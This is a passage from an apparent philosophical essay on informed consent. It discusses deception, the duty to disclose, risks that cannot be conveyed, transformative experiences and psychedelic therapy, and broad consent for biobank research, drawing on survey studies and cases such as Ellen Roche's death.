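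This describes Bang's complaint well, since his agreement to prostate surgery can stand even if it didn't cover cutting his cords. But surgeons and patients may differ on what the name of an operation includes. Foley regarded cutting the cords as a routine part of the operation, so to him "prostate operation" included it. The phrase probably didn't mean this to Bang, and since Foley was asking for Bang's permission, what Bang could be expected to understand should count for more.

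### What people think when someone lies

Most philosophers who write about consent think that a serious lie invalidates it. Sommers ran surveys to find out whether American adults agree. Participants read short stories in which someone says yes only because of a lie about a fact that the liar knows is decisive. They rated whether the person had consented, from 0 ("not at all") to 100 ("very much").

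| What the lie was about | Average consent rating |
|---|---|
| What the police were searching for | 82 |
| Whether a sexual partner was married | 77 |
| Whether a house had termites | 73 |
| The purpose of a research study | 73 |
| Whether insurance would pay for ankle surgery | 67 |
| Whether a partner had HIV, which he then transmitted | 49 |
| Whether a partner was the woman's boyfriend or his twin brother | 26 |

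The twin-brother story came from a study of 152 people who each read one of three stories. Between 48 and 100 people read each of the other stories. Of those who read the surgery story, 66 percent gave a rating above the midpoint and 35 percent gave the maximum. Sommers repeated five of the stories with a nationally representative sample of 252 people and got the same overall result.

In a study of 111 people, a woman who slept with a man because he lied about being married got an average consent rating of 76, but a woman who did so because he threatened to reveal an embarrassing secret got 31. Both women had said yes, so participants were not simply reporting agreement. They also disliked the liars and thought them immoral.

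The results for surgery are less clear than the table suggests. Another 101 people read about a patient who was about to have ankle surgery and wanted the surgeon to fix her bunion at the same time, but only if insurance would pay. In one version the surgeon lied that it would, and she agreed. In the other he told the truth, she refused, and he fixed the bunion anyway. The average consent rating was 8 after the refusal and 42 after the lie, which is much higher but still below the midpoint. Asked to vote as jurors, 60 percent said the lying surgeon had committed battery, compared with 69 percent for the surgeon who ignored her refusal, a gap that could easily be due to chance. So we can't conclude that most people think a patient's consent always survives a lie.

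Sommers then tested whether people's judgments of consent depend more on how much a lie matters to the person deceived or on how closely it concerns the act. In one story, Brett volunteers to let a professor examine him in front of medical students because he wants to do something useful. The professor lies either about whether the students will learn anything or about which part of Brett's body the exam will cover, saying it will be his abdomen and then examining his ears. Brett cares much more about being useful than about which part is examined. Yet across this story and two others, with 604 participants in all, people thought the lie about the act undermined consent more than the lie that mattered more to the person.

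This is close to the line the minimal understanding view needs. Brett must know which part of his body the professor will examine, but he can be wrong about the exam's purpose. Sommers finds this standard troubling because it treats the same features of an act as decisive for everyone, when consent is meant to let people decide for themselves what matters.

Explaining these judgments by what is "essential" to an act risks circularity if the only sign that a feature is essential is that people think a lie about it defeats consent. *Commonsense Consent and Action Representation* (2025) therefore looks for an independent measure in how people describe actions. A test based on the word "by" predicted their judgments about consent, while one based on what someone is "basically doing" did not. The first result suggests that people's sense of where an act ends does not merely reflect their views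 about consent. But because only one of the two tests worked, the choice of measure matters a good deal.

### Capable but careless

Ellen's surgeon did not lie to her, so studies of careless patients are more relevant to her case. In *Autonomy and the Folk Concept of Valid Consent*, Demaree-Cotton and Sommers (2022) asked whether people think valid consent requires a good decision or only the ability to make one. In their first study, 364 people read about someone who agreed to surgery, sex or a police search, and rated the validity of the consent on a seven-point scale. The average rating was 6.0 when the person was able to weigh the choice and thought carefully, 6.4 when the person was able to weigh it but didn't think at all, and 4.8 when the person was unable to weigh it.

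This seems to count against autonomous authorization, since participants accepted the careless person's consent while recognizing that the decision was not rational. A second study, with 384 people, also found no significant difference between careful and careless patients overall. But in one version the patient failed to inform himself although crucial information was available, which is nearly what Ellen did. Participants rated his consent between that of the careful patient and that of the incapable one, and the rating did not differ significantly from either. Demaree-Cotton and Sommers suggest that people may have been thinking of the medical norm of informed consent, or that the result may be noise.

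In the third study, carelessness did make a difference. A hospital patient named Jessica lets Sam sell her precious bracelet, and an innocent stranger buys it. Participants rated Jessica's consent 5.8 if she had thought carefully, 4.8 if she could have done so but didn't, and 2.8 if strong medication had made her unable to. The share who said the buyer now owned the bracelet fell from 81 percent to 57 and then 21 percent. Only 153 of the 303 people recruited remained after exclusions, mostly for failed attention checks, so the exact figures should be treated with some caution. Still, the results suggest that people don't think the ability to decide well is all that matters.

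Sommers is an author of both the 2020 and the 2022 studies, so the later one is not an independent check on the earlier. *Agency, desire, and the conceptual representation of consent* (2025) examines what a speaker ordinarily conveys by expressing consent, which affects how to interpret all such ratings.

### From common judgments to moral ones

If consent survives a lie about a fact, it presumably also survives innocent ignorance of that fact, since lying only makes things worse. So Sommers's results give the minimal understanding view some support, because they show that many people find it natural to separate what someone agreed to from why they agreed. Some philosophers are also sympathetic. *Consent and Deception*, a reply to Dougherty's work on sex and lies, argues that deception need not seriously undermine consent, and that when sexual deception is seriously wrong, its effect on consent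 may not be the only reason.

But common judgments about consent can be badly mistaken. Sommers describes a 1992 Texas case in which a man with a knife broke into a woman's bedroom. Afraid of being stabbed or infected with HIV, she agreed to sex if he wore a condom. A grand jury declined to indict him, apparently because several jurors thought her request amounted to consent. Their opinion is no reason to revise our view of rape. To trust the public about Brett's ears, we need a good argument for treating the body part as more important than the purpose, and the surveys don't provide one.

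They also provide little evidence about surgical risk. In both surgery stories the lie was about money, and a patient who is wrong about the bill still knows what will happen to his ankle. The lie about HIV is closer to hiding a danger of the operation because it concerned serious bodily harm, and people were evenly divided about it. The average was similar whether the partner caught the virus (49) or not (54), so their doubts seem to have been about the exposure to risk rather than the outcome.

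## Risks that are withheld and risks that nobody knows

Everyone who takes a new drug in a trial accepts dangers that nobody has discovered yet, and few people think this makes their consent invalid. But if a researcher has discovered a danger and keeps quiet about it, the consent seems invalid, even though the volunteer knows just as much as before the discovery. So whether consent is valid seems to depend partly on what the person asking for it knows.

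### A drug with four risks

Millum and Bromwich develop this point with two imaginary trials of a drug that has four risks, A, B, C and D. A candid researcher knows only about A and B. She tells her volunteer about both and adds that there may be unknown risks. A secretive researcher knows about A, B and C but tells her volunteer exactly the same thing. Neither researcher is to blame for what she doesn't know. Both volunteers understand everything they are told and agree to take the drug.

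The candid researcher's volunteer seems to give valid consent, while the secretive researcher's volunteer does not, even though both are competent, nobody threatens them, and they have understood the same facts. The candid researcher's volunteer doesn't hear about D either, so valid consent can't require hearing every truth about the drug. In an earlier version of the argument, Bromwich and Millum conclude that the only difference left is that the secretive researcher knows more than she tells.

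This is a problem for the standard view, which holds that researchers must disclose certain facts because participants must understand them. Millum and Bromwich consider two versions. On the *interests view*, which they attribute to David Wendler and Christine Grady, participants must understand every fact about the research that bears on their interests. On the *inducements view*, the personal test they attribute to Faden and Beauchamp, participants must understand what they themselves would consider relevant.

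Either version gives an obvious reason to mention C, since a volunteer who knows about it can protect himself better or choose more in line with what he cares about. But the candid researcher's volunteer doesn't know about C either, so if ignorance of C invalidates consent, it should invalidate his too. Taken strictly, both versions would make consent to research impossible. For example, whether a new compound will cure tuberculosis is certainly relevant to the volunteers, but the researcher testing it doesn't know.

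### Repairing the standard view

A defender could say that participants must understand only the relevant facts the researcher knows. This gives the right answer about both volunteers, but Millum and Bromwich object that it abandons the reason for requiring understanding. Nothing suggests that a volunteer can protect his interests by understanding exactly the facts that somebody else happens to know. Whether he knows what he is consenting to depends on his own beliefs and on what the trial is like, and it is hard to see how the researcher's knowledge could affect that.

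Another repair starts from the principle that people are obliged to do only what they can, and so requires participants to understand only the relevant facts they are able to learn. The secretive researcher's volunteer could have learned about C, because she could have told him. Millum and Bromwich reply by imagining that an acquaintance of the candid researcher's volunteer has just read an unpublished study that reveals C. The volunteer could now learn about C from the acquaintance, so the repair implies, implausibly, that his consent is invalid and that the researcher failed to disclose a risk she had never heard of.

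The defender might limit the requirement to what is publicly known, which would exclude the unpublished study. But if the secretive researcher had learned of C from her own unpublished data, her volunteer's consent would still look invalid, even though C was not publicly known. To explain this, the defender has to count the researcher's private knowledge again.

The two volunteers may also differ in what they understand. Each presumably believes that the researcher has mentioned every serious risk she knows about, and only the secretive researcher's volunteer is wrong. This difference seems real, but it doesn't save the standard view. His mistake is about her honesty, and it matters because she has hidden a risk from him.

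The argument is weaker against autonomous authorization as a whole. Faden and Beauchamp also require a person to be substantially free of control by others, and they can say that the secretive researcher's volunteer was not. Bromwich and Millum say their explanation of disclosure is compatible with autonomous authorization. The two trials also don't show that volunteers can validly consent while ignorant of disclosed risks, since both volunteers understood A and B.

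### Controlling a decision

Millum and Bromwich's own explanation is that the secretive researcher illegitimately controls her volunteer's decision. *Lies, Control, and Consent* (Bromwich and Millum 2018) compares this kind of control with coercion. Suppose Yadira wants fifty dollars from Dashawn. She could threaten to post intimate pictures of him online or, knowing that he worries about refugees, pretend to be collecting for refugee children. Either way, she takes over a decision that was his to make.

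A researcher can withhold a relevant fact with good intentions. In 1963 three researchers at the Jewish Chronic Disease Hospital in Brooklyn injected live cancer cells into 22 chronically ill patients to see how quickly a weakened body would reject them. The physician who obtained most of the consents described the injection as a skin test for immunity and said that a lump would form and then disappear. The researchers didn't mention cancer because they thought the word would cause needless fear and considered the fact medically immaterial. Bromwich and Millum call this *fraudulent disclosure*, which is withholding or misrepresenting a fact that one knows and has reason to think relevant, whatever the motive. The researchers' worry about how patients would react is good evidence that the fact was relevant.

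From this account Millum and Bromwich derive what a researcher must disclose. She must disclose a fact if and only if:

1. she knows it;
2. she has reason to think it is relevant to the other person's decision; and
3. she judges that the other person would reasonably expect to hear it.

A clinician can't steer a patient's decision by leaving out information she doesn't have, or information that makes no difference to the decision. She misleads patients if she stays silent when they expect her to speak. For example, if she lists the side effects of a lumbar puncture but leaves out headaches, patients will assume that headaches are rare or trivial.

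In the third condition, "reasonably expect" has to mean something closer to "have a right to expect" than to "predict". If it meant "predict", a hospital with a reputation for secrecy would owe its patients less information, and a physician who followed the Hippocratic advice to conceal most things might owe them almost none. But we can't work out from the idea of control what people have a right to be told.

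Bromwich and Millum's treatment of secrets has the same difficulty. They imagine a volunteer who refuses to support adulterers and asks whether the researcher has ever been unfaithful. They think the researcher may keep this private, as long as she openly says that she is withholding it. Now suppose she has signed a lucrative contract to keep a drug's risks secret, and tells her volunteers so. She deceives nobody here either, but Bromwich and Millum think she was wrong to sign, because she already had a duty to disclose those risks. The difference is that her right to privacy covers her marriage but not the drug's risks.

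The conditions also cover what a researcher knows about the limits of her knowledge. The candid researcher knows that her understanding of the drug is incomplete, and volunteers would want and expect to be told this. If she had described the drug as fully understood, she would have misrepresented something she knew, even though she had never heard of C.

Researchers can keep a person ignorant of risks by describing them in terms she can't understand, as effectively as by saying nothing. A researcher who explains the risks in English to someone she knows speaks only Spanish controls what that person learns. Bromwich and Millum also describe Tiffani, who has Parkinson's disease and is afraid of making it worse. An investigator tells her that a drug may cause "blockade of transmission of certain electrical impulses in the heart", a phrase from a real consent form. Although he has mentioned the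 risk, she still has no idea whether the study is safe for her.

Such language is common. Bromwich and Millum cite a study that found that the standard consent-form wording provided by American medical schools' review boards averaged a tenth-grade reading level. By a common estimate, about half of American adults read at or below an eighth-grade level. If Ellen's form was like this, it is doubtful that she had a fair chance to learn what was in it.

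Whether researchers have disclosed enough also depends on what they know about their audience. Dr Singh, another of Bromwich and Millum's characters, learns at a conference how often patients mistake research for treatment, but goes on enrolling patients with the same explanation as before. She now knows that this explanation is likely to mislead them, and Bromwich and Millum think she fails in her duty to disclose.

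Doctors can also mislead by choosing which true things to say. *Influence of selective phrasing on consent to DNAR* applies Millum and Bromwich's account to orders not to attempt resuscitation. It raises the concern that a doctor who is too selective may undermine consent even when the order is expected to be best for the patient.

### Failing to help

Dougherty explains the secretive researcher's fault as a failure to help, building on the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's hazardous waste case. If the pedestrian is hurt while taking a shortcut across the officials' site, we can't tell from the pedestrian's thoughts alone whether the pedestrian has a complaint. We also need to ask whether the officials had a good reason to dig, took reasonable steps to reduce the danger, and publicized it. In *Responsibility and the value of choice* (2013), Scanlon argues that what fundamentally matters is whether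 a person *had* a choice in the right way, rather than whether they made one.

Dougherty turns this into the Facilitative Duty Principle. If X has a duty to help Y decide, and Y chose as they did because X breached it, then X cannot appeal to Y's choice to justify interfering with Y's body, property or anything else under Y's authority. The secretive researcher therefore can't rely on her volunteer's agreement if he agreed only because she hid C. If he would have agreed anyway, he can complain that she was careless with his decision, but not that she acted against his will.

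The principle also covers failures that don't involve information. In one of Dougherty's cases, a physician gives an anxious patient a sedative that makes people think less clearly and worry less about risks, and the patient agrees to an operation because of the sedative's effects. The physician had a duty to help the patient decide, but instead impaired the patient's ability to do so.

Consent-receivers have a duty to disclose only what they can reasonably be expected to know. Dougherty imagines a researcher in 1900, when nobody knows that radioactivity is dangerous, who gives a patient a radium enema after disclosing every risk the researcher knows of. In 2000, another researcher gives a patient a radium enema, knowing about the danger but not mentioning it. Only the patient in 2000 can complain that the researcher's failure to disclose the danger invalidated the consent.

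This doesn't quite show that the patient in 1900 gave valid consent. The patient lacked the understanding of major risks that Dougherty separately requires. The researcher didn't know this and may have been entitled to go ahead, but it is less clear whether the patient released the researcher from a duty or the researcher merely had an excellent excuse. The candid researcher's volunteer is in a better position because he at least knew there might be undiscovered risks, which a patient who believed radium was a well-understood remedy would not have known.

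Dougherty doesn't think control explains every failure to disclose. A researcher who doesn't hand out information sheets because she believes nobody reads them fails in her duty, but she isn't controlling anyone. If a professor lazily writes a sloppy course description, students can complain that this negligence influenced their choices, but it would be odd to call the negligence control or fraud.

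Bromwich and Millum can answer that fraudulent disclosure, as they define it, requires no intention to mislead or even to obtain consent. The lazy researcher knows what is on the sheets, has reason to think it relevant, and doesn't pass it on. But "control" then means little more than that her omission affected the information participants had, which strains the comparison with Yadira's threat. It is more natural to say that she owed the participants some help and didn't give it.

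### The researcher who should have known

The two accounts seem to disagree about negligence. Suppose a researcher discloses the risks she knows about, A, B and C, and says there may also be unknown risks. She has never heard of risk D, although it is widely reported in the medical literature and most of her colleagues know of it. Her volunteer agrees to take part, but he would have refused if he had known about D.

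Bromwich and Millum think the participant's consent may still be valid. The researcher knows no more about D than he does, so she can't control him by withholding information about it. She has wronged him by violating a separate professional duty to keep up with her field, but she hasn't overridden his autonomy.

Dougherty doesn't discuss this researcher, but the Facilitative Duty Principle seems to imply that the volunteer's consent is invalid. We can reasonably expect her to know what most of her colleagues know, so she had a duty to tell him about D. He agreed because she didn't tell him, so she can't appeal to his agreement.

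Bromwich and Millum could reply that researchers must read the journals to keep participants safe and do good science, not to help people decide. The researcher's duty would then be like the political candidate's duty to declare donations, which the candidate can breach without trespassing at the neighbor's dinner. But researchers should learn about a drug's dangers partly so that they can tell the people who will take it. Bromwich and Millum themselves say that the researcher should have known about D and told the volunteer.

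Their treatment of deliberate ignorance makes their position harder to defend. They hold that a researcher exercises illegitimate control if she *chooses* not to learn something she has reason to think relevant. But she too may know no more about D than her volunteer, so the negligent researcher's ignorance can't be enough to show that she has no control. Many cases also fall between negligence and deliberate ignorance. A researcher might leave an article unread because its title suggests bad news and the trial starts on Monday. It would be strange if the volunteer's rights over his own body depended on exactly why she didn't read it.

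Ellen Roche's death shows how hard negligence can be to judge. Roche, a healthy 24-year-old laboratory technician, died in 2001 after inhaling hexamethonium in an asthma study at Johns Hopkins. CMAJ, the Canadian Medical Association's journal, reported that she had signed a consent form that warned of possible wheezing. The lead researcher had searched a standard medical database and consulted current textbooks, but missed reports from the 1950s that the drug could be toxic. Federal investigators said that information about the danger had been readily available.

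On Dougherty's principle, whether the missed reports invalidated Roche's consent depends on whether the researcher should have searched further and whether Roche would have refused had she known. On Bromwich and Millum's account, the missed reports could invalidate her consent only if the researcher knew of the danger or chose not to find out. The Food and Drug Administration also faulted the researcher for failing to report side effects in an earlier patient. If Roche didn't hear about those either, that would be withholding, and both accounts could explain why her consent was invalid.

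Dougherty's principle implies that two volunteers might hear the same words from two equally ignorant researchers and only one give valid consent, because the other's researcher could have found the missing risk in a journal. This may seem odd. But the candid and secretive researchers also say the same words, and we readily accept that the validity of consent there depends on what the researcher knows. If what she knows can affect whether consent is valid, it is not much stranger that what she ought to know can affect it too.

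A more practical worry is how much investigation this would require. In *Lies, Control, and Consent*, Bromwich and Millum raise it against Dougherty's earlier view that consent fails if the act has any feature the consent-giver would have refused to accept. They argue that two near-strangers about to have sex after a good first date would need at least an hour to go through possible objections, such as to how the other voted. On Dougherty's earlier view, Courtney's consent to storing the skis would also be invalid if neither she nor Candace knew that Stalin had owned them. Bromwich and Millum think it is valid, because Candace can't use knowledge she lacks to control Courtney.

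The Facilitative Duty Principle need not have these results, since we don't expect people to investigate a friend's skis or list their own faults before a date. Under the principle, an antique dealer who asks to store a collection in someone's house has to do more, and a researcher who asks healthy people to inhale a drug has to do far more.

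## Risks that cannot be conveyed or imagined

A doctor may know that an operation is dangerous and have no way of telling the patient. A doctor who has done everything possible to explain has breached no duty, and the patient has no grounds for complaint under the Facilitative Duty Principle. Dougherty uses a case called No Shared Language to argue that the patient's consent can still be invalid.

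### The refugee and the medic

Mortar fire has partly destroyed a shelter and trapped a refugee inside. A medic could pull the refugee out now, with a 50 percent risk of paralyzing them. The medic could instead wait for engineers to get the refugee out safely, with a 10 percent risk that the shelter will collapse first and kill the refugee. Or the medic could prop up the shelter with a beam, which would crush the refugee's foot. The two share no language. With gestures, the medic conveys the idea of moving the refugee, but not the risks or the other options. The refugee gives a thumbs-up.

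The refugee knows that the medic is offering to move them, so they have description understanding, and the medic has taken every reasonable step to help them decide. But Dougherty thinks the thumbs-up doesn't justify moving the refugee, because to consent validly they would have to know that being moved might paralyze them and that there are other options.

This verdict rests on what Dougherty calls the Absolute Position Principle. If X knows that Y made a choice because Y was not in a good enough position to make it, then X cannot appeal to that choice to justify interfering with Y's body, property or anything else under Y's authority. The threshold is "absolute" because it doesn't depend on what X can do to help. Dougherty adds a threshold for knowledge to the ones we already accept for capacity and freedom. A small child can't validly consent to surgery, however well the surgeon explains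 it. Nor can a patient who signs because a third party is holding a gun to their head, even if the surgeon can't remove the threat.

Consent has thresholds because it serves two purposes. It lets people keep others away from their bodies and property, and it lets them relax this protection when they want to. A very low threshold would protect people too little, and a very high one would prevent them from doing valuable things together. The right threshold depends on the choice, so someone may be sober enough to consent to a roller coaster ride but not to a tattoo.

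Dougherty concludes from the principle that valid consent requires understanding the risks and alternatives, but the principle is narrower than that. If the refugee would have chosen to be moved even with full knowledge, their ignorance doesn't explain the thumbs-up, so the principle doesn't rule out the medic's appealing to it. Dougherty's requirement would still make the consent invalid, because the refugee doesn't understand the risks and alternatives. In practice, the medic can't tell whether the refugee would have agreed anyway, and so has good reason not to rely on the thumbs-up.

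### What the medic should do instead

John Stuart Mill described a man about to step onto a bridge without knowing that it will collapse. If there is no time to ask him, you may hold him back, because that is in his interests. Dougherty thinks the medic's position is similar, and would be the same if the refugee were unconscious. Nobody can get valid consent in time, and doing nothing is also dangerous, so the medic must do what is best for the refugee, considering the refugee's preferences and values as well as their health. A thumbs-down could still make it harder to justify moving the refugee, because refusing takes less understanding than consenting.

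Let D, P and F stand for how bad death, paralysis and a crushed foot would be for the refugee. If the beam makes the rest of the wait safe, the options compare as follows.

| Option | What may happen | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| Move the refugee now | 50 percent risk of paralysis | 0.5 × P |
| Wait for the engineers | 10 percent risk of death | 0.1 × D |
| Prop up the shelter with a beam | A crushed foot | F |

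Moving the refugee is better than waiting only if death would be more than five times as bad for them as paralysis. The beam is better than waiting if a crushed foot would be less than a tenth as bad as death. For many people, moving would probably be the worst option, although it is the one the refugee agreed to. But a dancer and an accountant might rank the three options differently, and the medic can't ask. To act in the refugee's best interests, the medic therefore has to guess the preferences that informed consent would have revealed.

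### A reply on behalf of minimal understanding

Someone who thinks consent requires only minimal understanding can hold that the refugee's consent is valid and still agree that the medic shouldn't move the refugee. On this view, the refugee knew what the medic was offering and released the medic from the duty not to move them. But the medic also has a duty to look after the refugee's welfare, and waiting is probably safer. Millum and Bromwich took much the same view of Billy's brain implant.

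We can test this reply with a case in which the medic isn't trying to help the refugee. Suppose the refugee is safe where they are but is lying in front of a box of medicine that someone else needs. The medic gestures, the refugee gives a thumbs-up, and the medic moves them, which leaves them paralyzed. The refugee could complain that the medic took too little care of their welfare. They could also complain that they never agreed to run such a risk for a stranger. This second complaint is about what the medic had permission to do, and it seems at least as serious as the first.

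A defender of the minimal understanding view could answer that a 50 percent chance of paralysis is so large that it is part of what the medic does to the refugee. If so, the refugee didn't know what they were authorizing. This gives the right verdict, but only by counting a serious risk as part of the act, when the view was supposed to keep the two separate.

A defender could also appeal to control, as Bromwich and Millum do in the case of a researcher who explains risks in English to a Spanish speaker. But unlike the medic, that researcher could find an interpreter. It would be odd to say the medic controls the refugee's decision by being unable to speak to them.

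So I think Dougherty's verdict is right, but the numbers matter a great deal.

If the risk of paralysis were one in ten thousand, a thumbs-up would seem to be enough for valid consent. The case shows that people must know about large risks, but not that they must understand the whole context of what they permit.

Taylor holds that ignorance of a better alternative doesn't defeat consent. Suppose the refugee knows and accepts the risk of paralysis but doesn't know that engineers are on their way. Taylor would have to say that the refugee consents to being moved. Dougherty would say that the consent isn't valid. This is more convincing, since the refugee accepts a terrible risk only because they think they have no choice, and the medic knows that they do. When much less is at stake, a person can be in a good enough position to choose without knowing every alternative, as when someone agrees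 to date Jill without knowing that Jack is available.

### Choosing not to know and failing to understand

Dougherty allows two exceptions to the requirement that people understand everything a consent-receiver has to tell them. One is chosen ignorance. Under the Voluntary Ignorance Principle, a person who could have learned a fact but chose not to is responsible for not knowing it.

The other exception is for people who try to understand and can't. Under the Assumed Risk Principle, a person's consent can be valid even if they don't understand some fact, as long as the consent-receiver has done their duty to disclose it and the person knowingly accepts the risks of not understanding it. Suppose a patient still can't follow how an anesthetic might affect the heart after two explanations, but says they want the operation anyway. The doctor may have to try again when the patient is clearly lost,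 but doesn't have to keep explaining forever.

Dougherty considers a novice scuba diver who doesn't know that water pressure increases with depth. The diver can't be aware of the dangers of pressure, so it is hard to see how they could accept them. Dougherty replies that people can know that a risk exists, how likely it is and how bad it would be, without knowing what it is. A surgeon might convey that an operation has a large chance of minor side effects but fail to explain what they are. The patient could then take responsibility for not knowing the rest.

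This also sets the limit of the exception. The refugee can't take responsibility for their ignorance, because they don't know that the risk of paralysis exists, how large it is, or that there are other options. But they wouldn't need much more information to do so. If the medic could draw two people leaving the rubble, one on foot and one in a wheelchair, the refugee would learn most of what they need to know about being moved. A third drawing could show that engineers are coming.

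It matters whether people realize that they don't understand. Taylor mentions Arnon Keren and Ori Lev, who argue that false beliefs compromise a person's autonomy but ignorance doesn't. The patient who can't follow the explanation of the anesthetic is ignorant and knows it, so they can decide whether to go ahead anyway. A patient who wrongly believes that the anesthetic is harmless doesn't face that decision.

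Chosen ignorance is harder to limit. Some patients tell their surgeon that they don't want to hear the odds, and it would be harsh to refuse to operate on them. But someone who says this usually suspects that the odds are bad, and so has a rough idea of the size of the risk. Ellen may have had a rough idea too. Most adults know that people occasionally die in surgery, and if her operation was no more dangerous than she would have guessed, she may have known enough without reading the form. If it was far more dangerous, she was closer to the refugee's position.

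### Is it enough to know the size of a risk?

Dougherty's position lies between requiring people to understand the consequences and requiring them to understand only the act, and it faces objections from both sides.

Defenders of a higher standard can object that the size of a harm often depends on its nature. A surgeon might describe hoarseness as a minor side effect, which would be true for most patients but badly misleading for a singer. To tell a patient how bad a harm would be without saying what it is, the surgeon has to know what the patient cares about. Describing only the size of a harm works fairly well for death or the loss of a leg, which nearly everyone regards as serious, but poorly for harms that only some people mind.

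Defenders of a lower standard can point out that sometimes nobody knows the size of a risk. Volunteers in the first human trial of a drug can't learn how likely or how bad its undiscovered side effects are. If valid consent required even rough figures, these volunteers couldn't give it. Dougherty could reply that they need only know that the size is unknown and that the worst outcomes are very bad. That seems reasonable, but people learn much less from such a warning than from a figure.

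The position also has some internal tension. In a footnote, Dougherty writes that to understand that an act has certain risks, a patient must be able to *conceive* of those risks. Someone who knows only that there is a small chance of serious harm doesn't seem to conceive of any particular risk. Perhaps a person can conceive of "some serious harm", just as Cameron could conceive of "a surprise", but that description is just as thin as Cameron's, and Cameron's friend at least knew roughly which surprises Cameron would accept.

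The position is still workable despite these problems. They suggest that describing the size of a risk is good enough when the listener would judge the harm in about the same way as the person describing it. Cases are harder when the person consenting can't yet judge the outcome at all.

### Transformative experiences

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that some experiences teach people something they could only learn by having the experience, such as what it is like to see. These experiences can also change what people care about. Becoming a parent is the usual example. People can't know beforehand what it will be like, and a career that once mattered most to them may come to matter less.

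Villiger (2024), in *Giving Consent to the Ineffable*, explains why outcomes we can't imagine are a problem for consent. According to Paul, we judge how good an unfamiliar outcome would be for us by imagining it. If we can't imagine it, we can't estimate its value, so we can't compare it with the alternatives. And if our preferences will change, it is unclear whether to judge by our present ones or our later ones.

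One of Paul's examples is a saxophonist, blind from birth, who is considering an operation that would let him see. His music draws on his highly trained hearing, and he has built his life around sound and touch. He could understand every step of the operation and still not know whether sight would improve his life or spoil what he loves about it. Paul's argument is therefore also a problem for Dougherty's fallback, because the saxophonist knows what the operation is meant to do but not how good or bad the result would be for him.

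Egerton and Capitelli-McMahon (2023), in *Transformative experience and the principle of informed consent in medicine*, conclude that informed consent is "unequal to the task" of guiding clinicians through decisions about transformative experiences. They stress that patients make these decisions with clinicians who have more power and expertise.

*Can unpredictability undermine consent?* (Sakr, 2025) responds to Joona Räsänen's argument that consent to abortion may be less stable than people assume, because abortion can change a person's values and outlook. Sakr points out that continuing a pregnancy can be just as transformative, and that nobody demands special consent procedures for giving birth. The law requires doctors to disclose material clinical risks and reasonable alternatives, but it doesn't require patients to predict how a decision will change them. If it did, patients could validly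 consent to hardly any major medical decision.

Sakr's comparison is a good objection to singling out abortion, but it is weaker as a general defense of consent, because continuing a pregnancy doesn't require giving a doctor permission, as an abortion does. The saxophonist can likewise refuse the operation without knowing what he is missing, and nobody would call his refusal invalid. Still, it would be very odd to tell him that he can't agree to the operation, since he would then have to stay blind because he has never seen.

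### Consent to psychedelic treatment

In psychedelic-assisted therapy, a patient takes a drug such as psilocybin with support from therapists. The drug can make people feel they have lost their sense of self and change their values and personality. People often say nobody could have explained the experience to them beforehand.

Edward Jacobs, in *Transformative experience and informed consent to psychedelic-assisted psychotherapy*, argues that patients cannot give informed consent to the treatment's transformative effects. Jacobs distinguishes two functions of consent, protecting patients from things they haven't authorized and helping them make decisions that fit their values. A better explanation of the treatment may be enough for the first function. But patients can't know whether a decision fits their values if they can't know what the experience will be like or which values they will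 have afterward.

This distinction makes the disagreement with the minimal understanding view smaller than it looks. Only the first function matters for the validity of consent, and Jacobs grants that patients may be able to meet its standard. Patients have to know that the drug might change their values, because secretly changing someone's values with a drug would wrong them, and so this effect needs its own permission. But they can know that the change might happen without knowing how their values would change.

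William Smith and Dominic Sisti propose telling patients how psychedelic therapy might change them, such as by making them more extroverted or more open to new ideas. They also argue that people validly consent to marriages, new jobs and ordinary psychotherapy without being able to imagine them fully. Villiger finds the comparison unconvincing because ordinary psychotherapy changes people slowly, so patients can stop if they dislike how they are changing, and people can leave a new job they hate. A single psychedelic session can have lasting effects, and patients are advised to surrender to the experience during it.

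Villiger nonetheless thinks that many patients can consent, because they can rely on evidence instead of imagining the outcome. A patient needs to know roughly how likely the treatment is to make their life better or worse, and by how much in each case. Dougherty thinks a person can know these facts about a risk without knowing its nature.

The evidence Villiger cited in early 2024 looked favorable. A meta-analysis found that 57 percent of patients responded to the treatment and 45 percent went into remission. Across several studies, an average of 76 percent of participants said 6 to 14 months later that their psychedelic experiences were among the most meaningful of their lives. After their sessions, 0.9 percent of 250 participants at Johns Hopkins had negative symptoms, as did one of 110 (0.9 percent) at a Swiss laboratory. However, one case in 110 is compatible with a true rate as high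 as about 5 percent. The trials also excluded people with psychotic or bipolar disorders and gave participants a great deal of support, so Villiger limits the conclusion to similar patients and settings.

The patient's present condition matters too. The saxophonist likes his life and could lose a lot. A severely depressed patient wants their outlook to change, and may already have tried other treatments. Villiger compares such patients to trans people who know from experience that they will be deeply unhappy if they don't transition. They can't imagine life afterward, but they know enough about their present life to choose rationally.

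This is a good argument, but the figures are not equally useful. Patients already want to be less depressed, so the remission rate measures a benefit they value now. The finding about meaningful experiences comes from people whom the drug may have changed. Someone who joined a strict religious order might later call it the most meaningful thing they ever did, but that wouldn't reassure a person who dreads becoming religious. A low rate of regret also doesn't show that patients understood what they were choosing, since the treatment may have changed how they judge it.

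In one study that Villiger discusses, many people who had taken a psychedelic to quit smoking later called quitting one of the least important results. Villiger infers that they probably hadn't understood what the treatment would mean for them, and so couldn't have given informed consent. But quitting may have mattered a great deal to them beforehand and seemed unimportant only after the drug had changed their priorities. If they knew their priorities could change in this way, it is unclear why the change should count against their consent.

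*Autonomy Under Ignorance* (Fyfe and Lanphier 2025) responds to a broader version of Villiger's argument, on which informed consent can be valid even when nobody can remove the patient's ignorance before the treatment. The fact that doctors can't have a duty to convey what nobody can convey isn't enough to show that a patient's consent is valid without it. In No Shared Language, the medic had no duty to do the impossible either, but the refugee's consent still seems invalid. Unlike the refugee, the psychedelic patient knows there is something they can't imagine, has a fair idea of the chances of benefit and harm, and can compare the treatment with others.

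### Stored samples and future research

People who give blood or tissue to a biobank often can't know what researchers will do with it, because nobody has planned the studies yet. *On the Complexities of Enabling Demonstrated Consent* (Alexiou, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of asking for their consent. Under *study-specific consent*, a donor permits one well-defined project. Alexiou and colleagues regard this as ethically robust but often impractical for a biobank that keeps samples for many years. Under *broad consent*, the donor permits future research with few or no specific restrictions, and researchers don't have to contact the donor again.

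A donor who gives broad consent knows what sample they are giving, who will keep it, and that it is for research, but not which questions researchers will ask, who those researchers will be, or what the results might suggest about the donor's family or community. On the minimal understanding view, this consent may still be valid if the donor and the biobank understand "research" to include the same things. The Havasupai's consent did not meet this condition, because they thought they were helping with research on diabetes.

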